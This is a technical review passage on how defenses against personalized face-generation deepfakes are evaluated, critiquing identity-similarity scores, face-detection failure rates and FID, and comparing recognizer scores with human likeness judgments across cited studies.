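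Thresholds calibrated on real photos may not suit generated faces either. *On the Capacity of Distinguishable Synthetic Identity Generation under Face Verification* (2026) warns that a threshold calibrated on LFW, a set of real photos, may not have the same false-match rate on DigiFace, a set of synthetic faces.

Setting the threshold by a false-accept rate limits how often the software mistakes one person for another, which makes sense at a border gate, but it doesn't mark the point at which people stop recognizing the victim. Tightening the rate from one in 100 to one in 10,000 raises the threshold, so more generated images fall below it and the defense appears stronger, even though the images are the same.

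A fixed threshold can also credit a defense for low scores that are due to a weak generator. In *No Way To Steal My Face* (2026), the average similarity of unprotected outputs ranged from 0.30 to 0.67 across seven personalization methods, and was below 0.5 for four of them. The paper's defense reduced the strongest generator's average to 0.32, which is still higher than the weakest generator's average of 0.30 without any defense.

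### The recognizer and the reference photos

Match rates can vary widely between recognizers, even at the same false-accept rate. In *IDDM*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran generated portraits through seven recognizers, each with a threshold set to accept one in 10,000 pairs of different people. With no defense and the portrait prompt, one recognizer matched 30% of the faces to the right person and another matched 86%. Someone who tested only with the first might conclude that the generator produced poor likenesses.

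Which defense did better also depended on the recognizer. Dai and colleagues' method trains a personalized generator to make portraits that software can't easily link to the user, while a rival called GIFT alters the portraits after they are generated. AdaFace, a widely used recognizer, matched slightly fewer faces under their method (25.9%) than under GIFT (28.6%). The recognizer that had matched the most undefended faces gave the opposite ranking, with 40.4% matched under their method and 38.5% under GIFT. An attacker who wants to link portraits to names can try several recognizers, so a cautious tester would give most weight to the one that still matches the most faces.

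The choice of reference photos also affects the score, though less obviously. Dai and colleagues set aside separate photos for scoring. Park and colleagues have four photos of each person, so they use the clean versions of the attacker's training photos as the reference, which favors generated faces that copy the pose and lighting of a training photo. Deng and colleagues found that differences in pose and age widen the angle between photos of the same person, so ten-year-old reference photos can lower ISM even without a defense.

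Comparing a face with the average of several photos also gives a higher score than averaging its scores against each photo. In Deng and colleagues' test, the photos were scattered 28 degrees around their mean. With that spread, an ISM of 0.50 against the mean corresponds to about 0.44 against single photos. Few researchers would consider a difference of 0.06 between two defenses negligible.

### When the detector finds no face

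The face detection failure rate (FDFR) counts a missing detection as a success for the defense, but detectors also miss many faces when no defense is used. In undefended tests by Dai and colleagues, the SCRFD detector found a face in only 57% of the images generated for "a photo of sks person", an FDFR of 0.43. On the same face collection and prompt, also without a defense, Le and colleagues measured an FDFR of 0.10 with RetinaFace, and Park and colleagues measured 0.025, though their generators and settings also differed.

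SCRFD found a face in just 8% of the undefended images generated from the prompt "a photo of sks person with big eyes". That is a face detection failure rate (FDFR) of 0.92, compared with 0.63 on VGGFace2 for the strongest defense in *Anti-DreamBooth*. Judged by FDFR alone, the prompt would protect people better than the defense.

It's hard to believe that 92% of those pictures had no visible face. The faces may have filled the frame, leaving the detector without the surroundings it needs. The padding that Park and colleagues add would help with such images. The confidence cutoff matters too, because at a cutoff of 0.9 a face detected with a confidence of 0.85 counts as absent. A detector can also mistake a patch of texture for a face, which lowers FDFR and adds the patch to ISM as a very poor likeness.

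Parlayıcı and colleagues also treat a missing detection as a success, because a system cannot match a face it cannot find. This rule is fair for a defense against automated face search, but a classmate may recognize a face that is too close, too tilted or too distorted for the software to find.

Testers could check how often this happens by showing people a sample of the images the detector rejected and asking whether they see a face, and whose it is. The user study in *Anti-DreamBooth* can't be used to measure this, because Le and colleagues asked participants to count the images with good quality and those with the correct identity, but didn't ask separately about images in which the detector had found no face.

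## Do identity scores agree with human judgments of likeness?

A fall in ISM is evidence of protection only if people also see less likeness in the faces that score lower. Several research groups have compared face recognizers with human raters, using face swaps, edited photos and generated faces of people who do not exist. Recognizers and raters agree well when faces are nearly identical or plainly different, but much less in between, where the output of a partly effective defense is likely to fall.

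### Which of two faces is closer?

Ratings of likeness on a scale are hard to compare, because one rater's 60 may be another's 80. Researchers therefore often use a forced choice. A rater sees a triplet of pictures, consisting of a reference face R and two other faces, A and B, and has to pick whichever looks more like R. The researchers then compute the recognizer's similarity for R and A and for R and B. If the higher similarity belongs to the face that most raters picked, the triplet counts as an agreement:

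agreement = (triplets on which the score and the majority favor the same face) / (all triplets scored)

Random guessing would match the raters on 50% of the triplets, so 70% agreement is only 20 points better. A recognizer that matched the raters on 40% of the triplets and guessed on the other 60% would reach 70% (40 + 60/2 = 70).

Kumagai, Wöhler and colleagues (2025), in *PerFace*, collected 6,400 triplets because they wanted to anonymize people in photos with face swaps, which works only if viewers see a different person. For each triplet, they put three people's faces into the same target picture. Hair and skin tone stayed the same, so annotators had to compare the faces themselves. Eighteen annotators judged the triplets, with three valid judgments for each. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who failed a check question in which two of the pictures showed the same person.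 They scored the recognizers only on triplets where all three annotators agreed.

In *AlignFace*, Huang, Zhang and Lim (2026) started with four photos of each of 120 people and made two altered versions of every photo, changing between 3 and 15 features such as eyebrow shape, jaw width or hair length. Each original and its two altered versions made one of 480 triplets, with the original as the reference. Seventy-eight people made 120 choices each, and the researchers kept 8,880 of these ratings. They excluded triplets on which the raters were split, with 30% to 70% choosing the same face.

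The table compares the two sets of results. Huang and colleagues published each score's gap to their own metric, so the approximate figures in the last column are 87.0% minus that gap.

| Score | Type | Swapped faces | Edited faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | Face recognizer | 70.1% | about 75% |
| FaceNet | Face recognizer | 71.5% | about 70% |
| CosFace | Face recognizer | – | about 72% |
| VGG Face | Face recognizer | 75.0% | – |
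| BlendFace | Identity network designed for face swapping | 57.6% | – |
| SSIM | Compares local patterns of light and dark | – | about 70% |
| LPIPS | General image similarity | – | about 75% |
| CLIP | Network trained on images and captions | – | about 79% |
| DreamSim | General image similarity, fitted to human choices | – | about 80% |
| New metric trained on the study's own ratings | Face similarity | 91.7% | 87.0% |

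BlendFace, the only network in the table built for face swapping, did little better than guessing on swapped faces. The differences among the other recognizers may be partly due to chance. All the percentages for swapped faces correspond to whole numbers of triplets out of 144, which suggests a test set of about that size. If so, ArcFace trailed VGG Face by only seven triplets.

One might suspect that 70% is simply as high as any score can go, because people's judgments of likeness are too erratic to predict. The retrained network rules this out. Kumagai and colleagues started from ArcFace and adjusted it with a loss that compares the face the raters chose with the one they rejected:

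loss = max( 0, cos(reference, rejected) − cos(reference, chosen) + 0.1 )

The loss is zero once the chosen face scores at least 0.1 higher than the rejected one. In one published example, ArcFace scored the chosen face 0.288 and the rejected face 0.314, so the order was wrong and the loss was 0.126. After retraining, the scores were 0.183 and 0.055, and the loss was zero. Across the test set, agreement rose from 70.1% to 91.7%.

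Some of this gain came from overlap between the training and test faces. But when neither the inserted faces nor the target picture had appeared in training, the retrained network still did much better than the original ArcFace, reaching 86.2% compared with 69.0%. Both were the same kind of network and used the same kind of picture, so the pictures contained information that predicts what people see, and ArcFace wasn't using it well. This fits ArcFace's training, which never rewards ranking strangers by how much they look alike.

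On the edited faces, all three recognizers agreed with raters significantly less often than the new metric did. The new metric's lead over CLIP and DreamSim was small enough to be due to chance. ArcFace did no better than LPIPS, and FaceNet did no better than SSIM, a formula that uses no face-specific information.

The test may have put the recognizers at some disadvantage. Hair length strongly influenced the raters, but a normal face-recognition crop cuts off much of the hair. Huang and colleagues also describe shrinking the pictures to 112 by 112 pixels for the recognizers but do not mention aligning them by landmarks, and poor alignment can change similarity scores considerably. A careful ISM pipeline might have done better than 75%, though it would still have missed much of the hair.

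The new metric's agreement with human judgments was 81.3% when the researchers trained it on only one of their two photo collections, whether they tested it on that collection or the other. It seems to carry over to new photos fairly well, but it needs a good deal of human data to reach 87% agreement.

### Raters see different things

Raters in the edited-face study also disagreed with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.604. If raters chose A and B equally often, this means two raters picked at random gave the same answer about 80% of the time. Comparing a score with the majority answer hides this disagreement.

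Part of the variation may depend on whether the rater and the face belong to the same ethnic group. Psychologists have long reported that people recognize faces from their own ethnic group more easily than faces from other groups. Huang and colleagues recruited 35 White and 35 Asian raters, among others, and fitted separate statistical models to judgments of own-group and other-group faces to estimate how much each edited feature contributed to the raters' choices.

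| Feature | Share of influence, own-group faces | Share of influence, other-group faces |
|---|---|---|
| Hair length | 20% | 7% |
| Ratio of face height to width | 16% | 10% |
| Eye size | 10% | 3% |
| Skin texture | 2% | 8% |
| Skin color | 2% | 7% |

Raters relied more on hair length and overall face shape when judging faces from their own group, and more on skin when judging faces from another group. Even the new metric agreed better with judgments of own-group faces than with judgments of other-group faces, possibly because only 40 of the 120 people in the photos were Asian.

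These differences could affect tests of defenses. Many protective perturbations leave noise and odd texture on the generated face. If raters give more weight to skin when they judge people from another group, they may see a larger loss of likeness than the victim's family would. Nobody has tested this on protected outputs, but recording the ethnicity of both raters and depicted people would take researchers little effort.

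The evidence for an own-group effect in generated faces is mixed. In *Limitations of Face Image Generation*, Rosenberg, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) asked people whether an original and an edited generated face showed the same person, and reported that their results seem to contradict the effect. But their surveys were poorly suited to detecting it. Each had about 85 participants, only around 1% of them East Asian, so that group's answers came from roughly one person per survey.

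### Same person or not?

Triplet judgments rank faces by similarity, but someone who sees a deepfake has to decide whether it shows a person they know. Mecke, Buschek and colleagues (2024) came closer to this decision in *Exploring the Lands Between*, where raters scored the similarity of two faces on a scale from 0 to 100 and also judged whether both showed the same person.

They generated 40 base faces with StyleGAN2, a program that makes photorealistic faces of people who do not exist. For each base face they made 28 comparison pictures. Some were copies or slight variations of the base face, some were unrelated faces, and some were blends of the two. Others were "optimized" faces, made by a search algorithm that started from an unrelated face and repeatedly changed it to bring it closer to the base face, as measured by the open-source face recognizer Dlib. One hundred participants gave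 11,200 ratings, ten for each of the 1,120 pairs.

| Comparison picture | Ratings of "same person" | Pictures that Dlib matched |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 98% | 100% |
| Blend, 25% of the way to another face | 59% | 88% |
| Blend, halfway | 13% | 35% |
| Blend, 75% of the way | 2% | 7% |
| Unrelated face | 2% | 2% |
| Optimized face, closest setting | 31% | 99% |

The software's results match human judgments at both ends of the blend but not in the middle, where Dlib accepts many faces that most people would reject. A stricter threshold would remove much of the disagreement for the blends. It wouldn't help with the optimized faces, because Dlib ranks them in the wrong order relative to the blends, and changing the threshold doesn't change the ranking. Dlib measures distance, so lower numbers mean a closer match. The optimized faces in the table had an average distance of 0.31 from the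 base face, compared with 0.42 for the 25% blends. Dlib therefore scored the optimized faces as closer matches, although human raters were about half as likely to say they showed the same person.

The researchers also calculated correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship between two quantities and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Across all picture types, Dlib's distance had a correlation of −0.765 with the share of raters who answered "same person". A negative correlation is expected, because raters should answer "same person" less often as distance increases. The correlation was −0.712 for FaceNet512 (a version of FaceNet), −0.632 for VGG-Face and −0.512 for OpenFace. These correlations are strong enough to support using the better recognizers as a rough guide to likeness.

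On the optimized faces alone, the correlation weakened to −0.589 for Dlib and −0.38 for FaceNet512. This probably wasn't mainly because the range of pictures was narrower, which often weakens correlations. Dlib's correlation held up well within other narrow groups, at −0.796 on the blends alone and −0.787 on the slight variations. The search had found faces on which the recognizer and the raters relied on different things. FaceNet512 was affected too, although it had played no part in the search.

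Mecke and colleagues also examined the pairs on which Dlib and people disagreed most. The pairs that Dlib rated as much more alike than people did were mainly of children. Those that people rated as more alike differed in age, pose or accessories. If a test of a defense used a recognizer that confuses children, it would count the defense as having failed to protect a schoolgirl when the generated face was another child's. If glasses or a turned head lowered the recognizer's similarity score, the test would count the defense as successful when people could still see who it was.

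LPIPS had a correlation of −0.814 with the raters' answers, stronger than that of any recognizer, and CLIP and DreamSim did well on edited faces. But the surveys by Rosenberg and colleagues show why general measures of image similarity should not replace face recognizers.

The researchers used two text-to-image generators to make faces, then edited the faces to look older or younger, smile, wear sunglasses or have facial hair. Each of three surveys covered 600 pairs of original and edited faces, with about three ratings per pair. They used Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of raw values, to compare the "same person" answers with two scores, CLIP-I and DINO-I. Each score is the cosine similarity between the two images' embeddings, and each uses a different general-purpose image network.

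| Survey | CLIP-I | DINO-I |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.147 | 0.107 |
| Celebrities, Realistic Vision | 0.197 | 0.122 |
| Non-celebrities, Realistic Vision | 0.245 | 0.142 |

All six correlations are statistically significant, but with hundreds of pairs, even weak correlations can be. The strongest correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the rankings. Three ratings per pair measure human opinion coarsely, which lowers the correlations somewhat, but this coarseness can hardly explain why they are so low.

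The studies probably differ because their pictures changed in different ways. In the triplets of edited photos, every edit altered the person's features, and the researchers had masked the background. A larger change to the picture usually meant a larger change to the person, so a measure of overall change did well. Sunglasses, by contrast, change a large part of a picture without changing who is in it. Tests of personalization are more like the sunglasses case, because the attacker wants the same person in a new setting. A CLIP score might fall when the prompt moves the victim from an office to a beach, even if the new image preserves her face perfectly.

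### Clear cases and close ones

Face recognizers do best when it is clear whether two faces match. Text-to-image models that generate a group of people often give several of them the same face. In *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation*, Borse, Farhadzadeh and colleagues (2025) train a generator to avoid this. They use ArcFace to compare every pair of faces in a picture, and they give the generator a higher reward when the two most similar faces are less alike.

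ArcFace should suit this task because it usually gives a repeated face and a different person's face very different scores. The ratings that Mecke and colleagues collected support this, though for a different recognizer, Dlib. It matched every exact copy and only 2% of the unrelated faces, almost exactly as the raters did.

A recognizer can handle such cases well and still agree with people on only 70% of swapped-face triplets, because swapped faces differ much less from one another. Suppose a recognizer's score is the likeness people see plus random error, and the error in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.05. How often the recognizer ranks two faces correctly then depends on how much they differ in the likeness people see.

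| True difference in similarity | Correct order |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | practically always |
| 0.05 | 84% |
| 0.014 | 61% |

The recognizer is equally accurate in all three rows, and only the faces differ. A duplicated face and a stranger's face get scores that are far apart, as in the first row. The swapped faces' scores were often closer together, more like the last row. In another example that Kumagai and colleagues published, ArcFace gave the chosen face 0.287 and the rejected one 0.273, which is the right order but a margin of only 0.014.

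Agreement figures and correlations therefore depend on both the recognizer and the set of faces tested. Adding exact copies and complete strangers to a test will usually strengthen the correlation, because every reasonable score gets those right.

In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) trained six networks with the same architecture on different tasks, such as identifying people, recognizing objects or reconstructing pictures. They showed 864 participants six pairs of faces at a time and asked them to arrange the pairs from "same person" to most dissimilar. For each participant, they calculated the Spearman correlation between their order and the order each network predicted.

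Half of the face sets were random, and the other half were "controversial" pairs, which the researchers had optimized to make the networks disagree. With random, front-facing faces from a 3D model, none of the six networks was significantly better than another, but the controversial pairs revealed clear differences between them. A test on random faces can thus make a poor measure of likeness look as good as a better one.

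On random photorealistic faces, the network trained to identify people from real photographs predicted human judgments better than the other five networks did. This supports the basic idea behind ISM, although the network was not ArcFace and was trained without ArcFace's margin. On controversial photorealistic faces, it did about as well as the network trained to recognize everyday objects, and both did better than the other four.

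But even the best network fell well short of the noise ceiling, the highest agreement any single prediction could reach given how much participants differ. On random photorealistic faces, the identification network was 0.42 below the ceiling on the study's transformed correlation scale and only 0.30 above the worst network. On the controversial faces, the gap to the ceiling grew to 0.57.

The network trained on real identities also did poorly when pose differed. When the researchers used faces from the 3D model and turned the two heads in each pair to different angles, it came last on random pairs and second to last on controversial ones. The unusual look of the 3D faces may have contributed, since a network trained to identify such faces did much better. Still, personalized images routinely show the victim from new angles, so testers shouldn't assume that a recognizer will allow for differences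 in pose as people do.

Poor agreement on single triplets does not by itself make average ISM unreliable. Unlike these experiments, tests of defenses average over many images, so random errors largely cancel out. With the error assumed above, a true difference of 0.014 would be hard to see in one pair of images but easy to detect in the averages of a thousand.

Averaging over more images doesn't remove errors that all go in the same direction. Suppose defense A turns the generated head to the side, defense B alters the features, and the recognizer consistently underrates likeness in turned heads. Defense A will then get a lower ISM no matter how many images the researchers generate. The disagreements over children, age, pose and accessories suggest that recognizers make consistent errors. Two defenses that damage faces in different ways are therefore harder to compare than two strengths of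 the same defense. A large fall in ISM, like the one from 0.63 to 0.33 in the *Anti-DreamBooth* experiment, is more likely than a difference of 0.03 between two rival methods to reflect a loss of likeness that people can see.

### From the nearer face to a recognized victim

Agreement figures also depend on which triplets the researchers keep. Suppose 600 of 1,000 triplets have an obvious answer and people choose at random on the other 400. Three annotators choosing at random will all agree a quarter of the time, so a rule that keeps only unanimous triplets will retain the 600 obvious ones and about 100 of the rest. A recognizer that agrees with people on 75% of the obvious triplets and half of the others will score about 71% on the retained set, compared with 65% on all 1,000.

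Filtering out inconsistent triplets makes sense because a two-to-one majority is weak evidence of which face is closer, and a recognizer shouldn't be penalized for missing a judgment that is close to chance. The retrained ArcFace also improved more when Kumagai and colleagues left those triplets out of its training, reaching 86.2% on new faces compared with 75.3% when they trained it on all the triplets.

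The ambiguous pictures matter for harm, though. If four in ten classmates think a deepfake shows a particular girl, she has a serious problem, even though most would say it shows someone else. A filter that removes faces on which people disagree removes many of the cases where a defense has partly worked. ArcFace's agreement rates of 70.1% and 75% are therefore probably higher than they would be on all the faces a defended generator produces.

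A forced choice also makes raters pick A or B even if both are excellent likenesses of the victim or neither looks anything like her. A score could therefore agree with people on every triplet and still not show when viewers stop recognizing the person. Data from Mecke and colleagues show that people can find faces similar on average without agreeing that they show the same person. The correlation between the two kinds of human rating was 0.907 overall, but one group of slightly altered faces had an average similarity of 71 out of 100 and only 53% of its ratings were "same person".

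Even the same-person question is easier than recognizing someone outside a study. Participants saw the two faces side by side, whereas someone scrolling through a group chat sees one picture and has to match it to a person they remember.

None of these studies recruited raters who knew the depicted people personally, and the faces made with StyleGAN don't belong to real people. This lets researchers control for familiarity, but it excludes friends and relatives, who can recognize a face in pictures too poor for strangers to recognize. The retrained ArcFace was trained on strangers' choices, so its 91.7% agreement means that it predicts well which swapped face a stranger will find more similar. It could still miss a likeness that a friend or relative would recognize.

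Some raters may have recognized celebrities, since both triplet studies used photos from celebrity collections. The surveys of edited faces give weak evidence that familiarity affects how well scores match human judgments. With the same generator, CLIP-I's correlation with human answers was 0.197 for celebrities and 0.245 for invented people. But the edits also worked less well on the celebrities, which may explain the whole difference.

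## What FID measures in a test of a safeguard

Unlike ISM, which compares faces, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two whole batches of images without using a face recognizer. Researchers introduced it in 2017 to measure how realistic a generator's images are, and a low value normally means success. Papers on safeguards instead count a high FID as good protection.

### From two batches to one number

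*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) describes the four steps of computing FID, then examines where the computation goes wrong.

1. Embed. Inception-V3, a network trained to sort photos into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection, processes every image in both batches. The 2,048 numbers in its second-to-last layer serve as the image's embedding.
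2. Average. The mean of each number over a batch gives a list of 2,048 means, μ.
3. Measure the spread. A table of 2,048 by 2,048 entries, the covariance matrix Σ, records how much each number varies within the batch and how each pair of numbers varies together.
4. Compare. With g for the generated batch and r for the real one, the formula is:

FID = ‖μ_g − μ_r‖² + Tr( Σ_g + Σ_r − 2(Σ_g Σ_r)^½ )

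- The first term is the squared distance between the two lists of means. It grows when the average generated image differs from the average real one.
- The second term compares the spreads. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The term is zero when the two covariance matrices are identical.

With a single feature, FID is (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)². If the generated images average 3 on that feature with a standard deviation of 2, and the real ones average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, FID is 4 + 1 = 5. With many features, the second term also depends on which features rise and fall together.

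### Why a higher FID need not mean better protection

Guo and colleagues write that a higher FID for protected photos indicates a stronger defense, and Ye and colleagues interpret it the same way. The reasoning is that the attacker wants images like the victim's real photos, so output further from those photos means a less successful attack. But the FID formula has no term for who is in the pictures.

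FID does not measure whether each model depicts the right person, which is clearest when researchers pool many people into one calculation, as *DLADiff* does with 50. Suppose a defense made every fine-tuned model depict the next person on the list, so that the model trained on Anna's photos produced Ben, and the last model produced the first person. No attacker would get the person he wanted, but FID would not change because the pooled batch would contain the same pictures as before.

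The opposite error arises because FID, like an average ISM, obscures exceptions. Suppose a defense ruins 95% of the generated images but leaves 5% as perfect likenesses, so an attacker who generates 1,000 images gets 50 good ones. If the mean of the ruined images is a distance D from the mean of the real ones, the mean of the whole batch is still 0.95 D away, and the first term of the formula keeps 90% of its value.

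FID also responds to ordinary changes in the picture. In *DLADiff*, changing the prompt from "a photo of sks person" to "a dslr portrait of sks person" raised FID from 53 to 93 on CelebA-HQ with no defense. Keeping the first prompt and protecting the photos with Mist, an established defense, raised it to 94. Someone shown only the FID values could not tell a new prompt from a safeguard. The face recognition scores did differ, but they showed less resemblance to the person after the change of prompt (ISM 0.36) than with Mist (0.52).

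An experiment on purification shows how far FID can rise while the face stays similar. In purification, the attacker uses a diffusion model to clean the protective perturbation off the photos before fine-tuning. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, purified photos protected with either *Anti-DreamBooth* or their own method, AntiPure.

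| Training photos | FID | ISM |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 37 | 0.69 |
| *Anti-DreamBooth*, 20 purification steps | 85 | 0.64 |
| AntiPure, 10 purification steps | 54 | 0.64 |

In the second row FID has more than doubled, but ISM has fallen by only 0.05. The last two rows have nearly the same ISM, but their FID values differ by 31 points. Yang and colleagues concede that AntiPure may not distort a person's identity but argue that its visible artifacts are enough for people to tell that the image is fake. If so, the defense may make people less likely to believe the image, but the person in it can still be identified.

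Cropping AntiPure's protected photos to the central three-quarters of their width and height, as an attacker might do to weaken the perturbation, raised FID from 91 to 152. On the usual reading, this means that the crop strengthened the defense. ISM also fell, from 0.55 to 0.48, but the share of images without a detected face rose from 5% to 34%. A plausible explanation is that a model trained on tightly cropped faces generates tightly cropped faces, which differ from the reference photos and which detectors often miss.

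FID also depends on whose photos are used in the test. Ye and colleagues found that FID was lower for people whose training photos were more consistent with one another. They attribute much of the variation between people to the fine-tuning method's sensitivity to its training photos, not to the defenses. A defense can therefore look weaker on someone who posts ten similar selfies than on someone who posts ten varied ones.

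Low FID values can also mislead. A defense that replaces the victim with a realistic stranger in a similar pose protects her identity well, but the output may still have a low FID against her real photos because the framing, lighting and clothing match.

### Too few images for 2,048 features

Researchers who develop image generators usually compute FID from 50,000 generated and 50,000 real images. Tests of safeguards use far fewer, and the smaller sample raises FID even when nothing is wrong with the images.

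One reason is that a covariance matrix estimated from n images records variation in at most n − 1 independent directions. With four photos of a person, the matrix shows variation in only three of the 2,048 directions. Two small batches from the same source will record variation in almost unrelated directions, so the formula treats them as differently spread.

The means are also unreliable. Suppose two batches come from the same distribution, with 2,048 independent features that each have a variance of 1, so the true FID is 0. The mean of one feature over n images has a variance of 1/n, so the difference between two such means has a variance of 2/n. Summed over all features, the expected squared distance between the means is 2,048 × 2/16 = 256 for batches of 16 images and 2 for batches of 2,048. The error in the second term is larger still, and standard results on random matrices give its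 approximate size if the features are normally distributed.

| Images in each batch | Expected first term | Expected second term, approximate | True FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 3,800 | 0 |
| 2,048 | 2 | 1,020 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0.08 | 42 | 0 |

Real Inception features are correlated and have other variances, so these figures do not carry over to published FID values, but the upward error does. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that in the worst case this error grows in proportion to d²/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of images. Keeping the error fixed therefore takes a number of images proportional to d², and d² is about 4.2 million for 2,048 features. In the paper's experiments on real generators, the ordinary estimate was sometimes still noticeably too high at 300,000 images. *A Practical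 Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances* (2024) reports a lower minimum of about 2,000 samples, above which FID clearly showed the difference between synthetic images and real ones from ImageNet.

Defense papers rarely use even that many images. Guo and colleagues have at most 180 real images, 12 of each of 15 people. Yang and colleagues generate 30 images for each of 50 people, or 1,500 per face collection. *DLADiff* compares 200 real photos with 1,000 generated ones, and notes that other papers calculate FID separately for each person, from a few real photos.

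On VGGFace2 with the training prompt, the pooled FID of five defenses lay between 165 and 194. When FID was calculated separately for each person in the same collection, the values lay between 293 and 314, and the order of the defenses changed. Against LoRA fine-tuning, the per-person values were also much higher than the pooled ones, but the order stayed the same. Pooling reduces the sampling error but mixes images of different people. Separate calculations avoid this but leave too few images per person to estimate a covariance matrix.

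The FID values are therefore hard to compare between papers. *Can Protective Perturbation Safeguard Personal Data from Being Exploited by Stable Diffusion?* (2023) measured FID for four fine-tuning methods on unprotected photos from CelebA-HQ, a dataset the three other papers in this table also used.

| Paper | FID with no defense, CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 37 |
| *DLADiff* | 53 or 93, depending on the prompt |
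| *Can Protective Perturbation Safeguard Personal Data from Being Exploited by Stable Diffusion?* | 140 to 157, depending on the fine-tuning method |
| Guo and colleagues | 140 or 169, depending on the fine-tuning method |

An FID of 125 was the highest in Yang and colleagues' purification experiment, but in Guo and colleagues' experiment it would have been lower, and so better, than the score for output from unprotected photos. Differences in generators, prompts, sample sizes and the software that shrinks the images for Inception all contribute to such gaps. According to *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021), different resizing functions can lead to vastly different scores.

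The sampling error cancels only in part when a tester uses the same number of clean and protected outputs. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the size of the error depends on the generator, so one model can score better than another just because its error is smaller. Protective perturbations often leave varied noise and texture in the output. If that noise increases the spread of the embeddings, it will probably increase the sampling error too, and some of the apparent protection will come from that error.

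Chong and Forsyth proposed correcting FID by calculating it at several sample sizes and extrapolating to an infinite sample. This works because, for a large sample of n images, the error is roughly a/n for some unknown constant a. In the simplest version, which Chen and colleagues describe, the tester splits N images into batches of 2N/3 and N/3, doubles the larger batch's FID and subtracts the smaller batch's. The error in the doubled value is 2a/(2N/3) = 3a/N, and the error in the smaller batch's FID is a/(N/3) = 3a/N, so the two cancel.

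The a/n rule fails for very small samples, however. *ArtFID* (2022), a version of FID adapted to artistic style, applies the correction to batches of at least 5,000 images. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) applied it to batches of 150 medical images, where it removed only 36% of the gap between the small-sample and full-sample values. Chen and colleagues' newer estimators are more efficient, and one needs only 10,000 images to match the accuracy of the older correction at 50,000. They also proved that no estimator can have a worst-case error below a limit proportional to √(d/n). A better estimator will therefore not make an FID calculated from 16 images of one person reliable.

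### How well FID agrees with people

The largest study of how well FID agrees with human judgment measured realism. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) collected 207,000 responses from more than 1,000 paid participants on the output of 41 generators. Participants saw either a generated image or a real one and had to say which it was. The more often they mistook a generator's images for real ones, the more realistic the researchers considered the generator.

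Inception-based scores correlated strongly with human error on CIFAR10, a collection of tiny, simple photos, but not on ImageNet or on pictures of bedrooms and faces. FID tended to rank diffusion models below an older type of generator, generative adversarial networks (GANs), although people found the diffusion models' images at least as realistic. Stein and colleagues ruled out the explanation that the diffusion models produced less varied images.

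Only nine of the generators made faces, so the evidence about faces is weaker than the total number of generators suggests. With nine data points, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so this study may have missed a moderate correlation between FID and the realism of faces.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found a reason for the disagreement. They added generated portraits one at a time to a batch of 49,999 and mapped which regions of each portrait most influenced FID. These regions were usually outside the face. ImageNet has no category for people or faces, so Inception's features respond to things in a portrait that do have a category, such as seat belts, bow ties and suits.

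They then lowered FID without altering any of the pictures. From 250,000 generated portraits, they selected 50,000 whose features best matched those of the real photos. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78, which would normally be considered a major improvement, but the selected portraits did not look clearly better. When they recalculated the distance with embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, it fell by only 4%. If the mix of clothes and backgrounds can lower FID this much, it can presumably raise it too. A defended generator's FID could therefore rise because a collar or a car interior has changed, even if the victim's face is intact.

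These results predate most current defenses, and neither study included deliberately disrupted images. Disruption may be an easier case, since almost any network can detect the difference between a face covered in blotches and a photograph. The ratings in *DLADiff* support this. Ten volunteers rated the quality of 50 generated faces per defense from 1 (unrecognizable or terrifying) to 5 (like the output from clean photos). The main comparison covers five defenses under four conditions. Pairing the defenses within each condition gives 40 pairs, and in 36 of them the defense with the higher pooled FID also had the worse human rating.

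FID agreed well with the human ratings about damage. This agreement is little evidence about likeness, because the volunteers did not have to identify the faces. On VGGFace2 with the training prompt, DisDiff ranked second of the five defenses on both FID and human ratings, yet its faces had the highest ISM.

### Replacements for FID

Proposals to replace FID change the network, the distance formula or both. Stein and colleagues kept the formula but replaced Inception with DINOv2, a network trained on images without category labels. This largely removed the disagreement between the metric and their participants. DINOv2's features reflected the overall structure of a picture as well as its main objects.

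Jayasumana and colleagues changed both parts in *Rethinking FID* (2024). Their metric, CMMD, uses CLIP embeddings and a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy. In its squared form, this is:

MMD² = (average similarity within batch A) + (average similarity within batch B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

The similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when they are near each other and falls toward 0 as they move apart. If two batches come from the same source, images are as similar across the batches as within them, so the expected CMMD is zero. This holds even for small batches if the calculation never compares an image with itself. CMMD needs no covariance matrix and does not assume that embeddings follow a bell curve. *M3-Score* (2026) recounts that Jayasumana and colleagues showed that FID can contradict human raters, miss gradual improvements and even improve when images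 are distorted, while CMMD behaved consistently.

Researchers have begun to report CMMD alongside FID, as in *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025), a paper on speeding up image generation. More alternatives appeared in 2026. *M3-Score* measures fidelity, memorization and coverage separately for generated radiology images. *What FID Hides* (2026) cites the Monge Inception Distance, which Berthet and colleagues proposed the same year. Chen and colleagues tested their corrected estimators on generators trained on ImageNet, using Inception, DINOv2 and CLIP embeddings.

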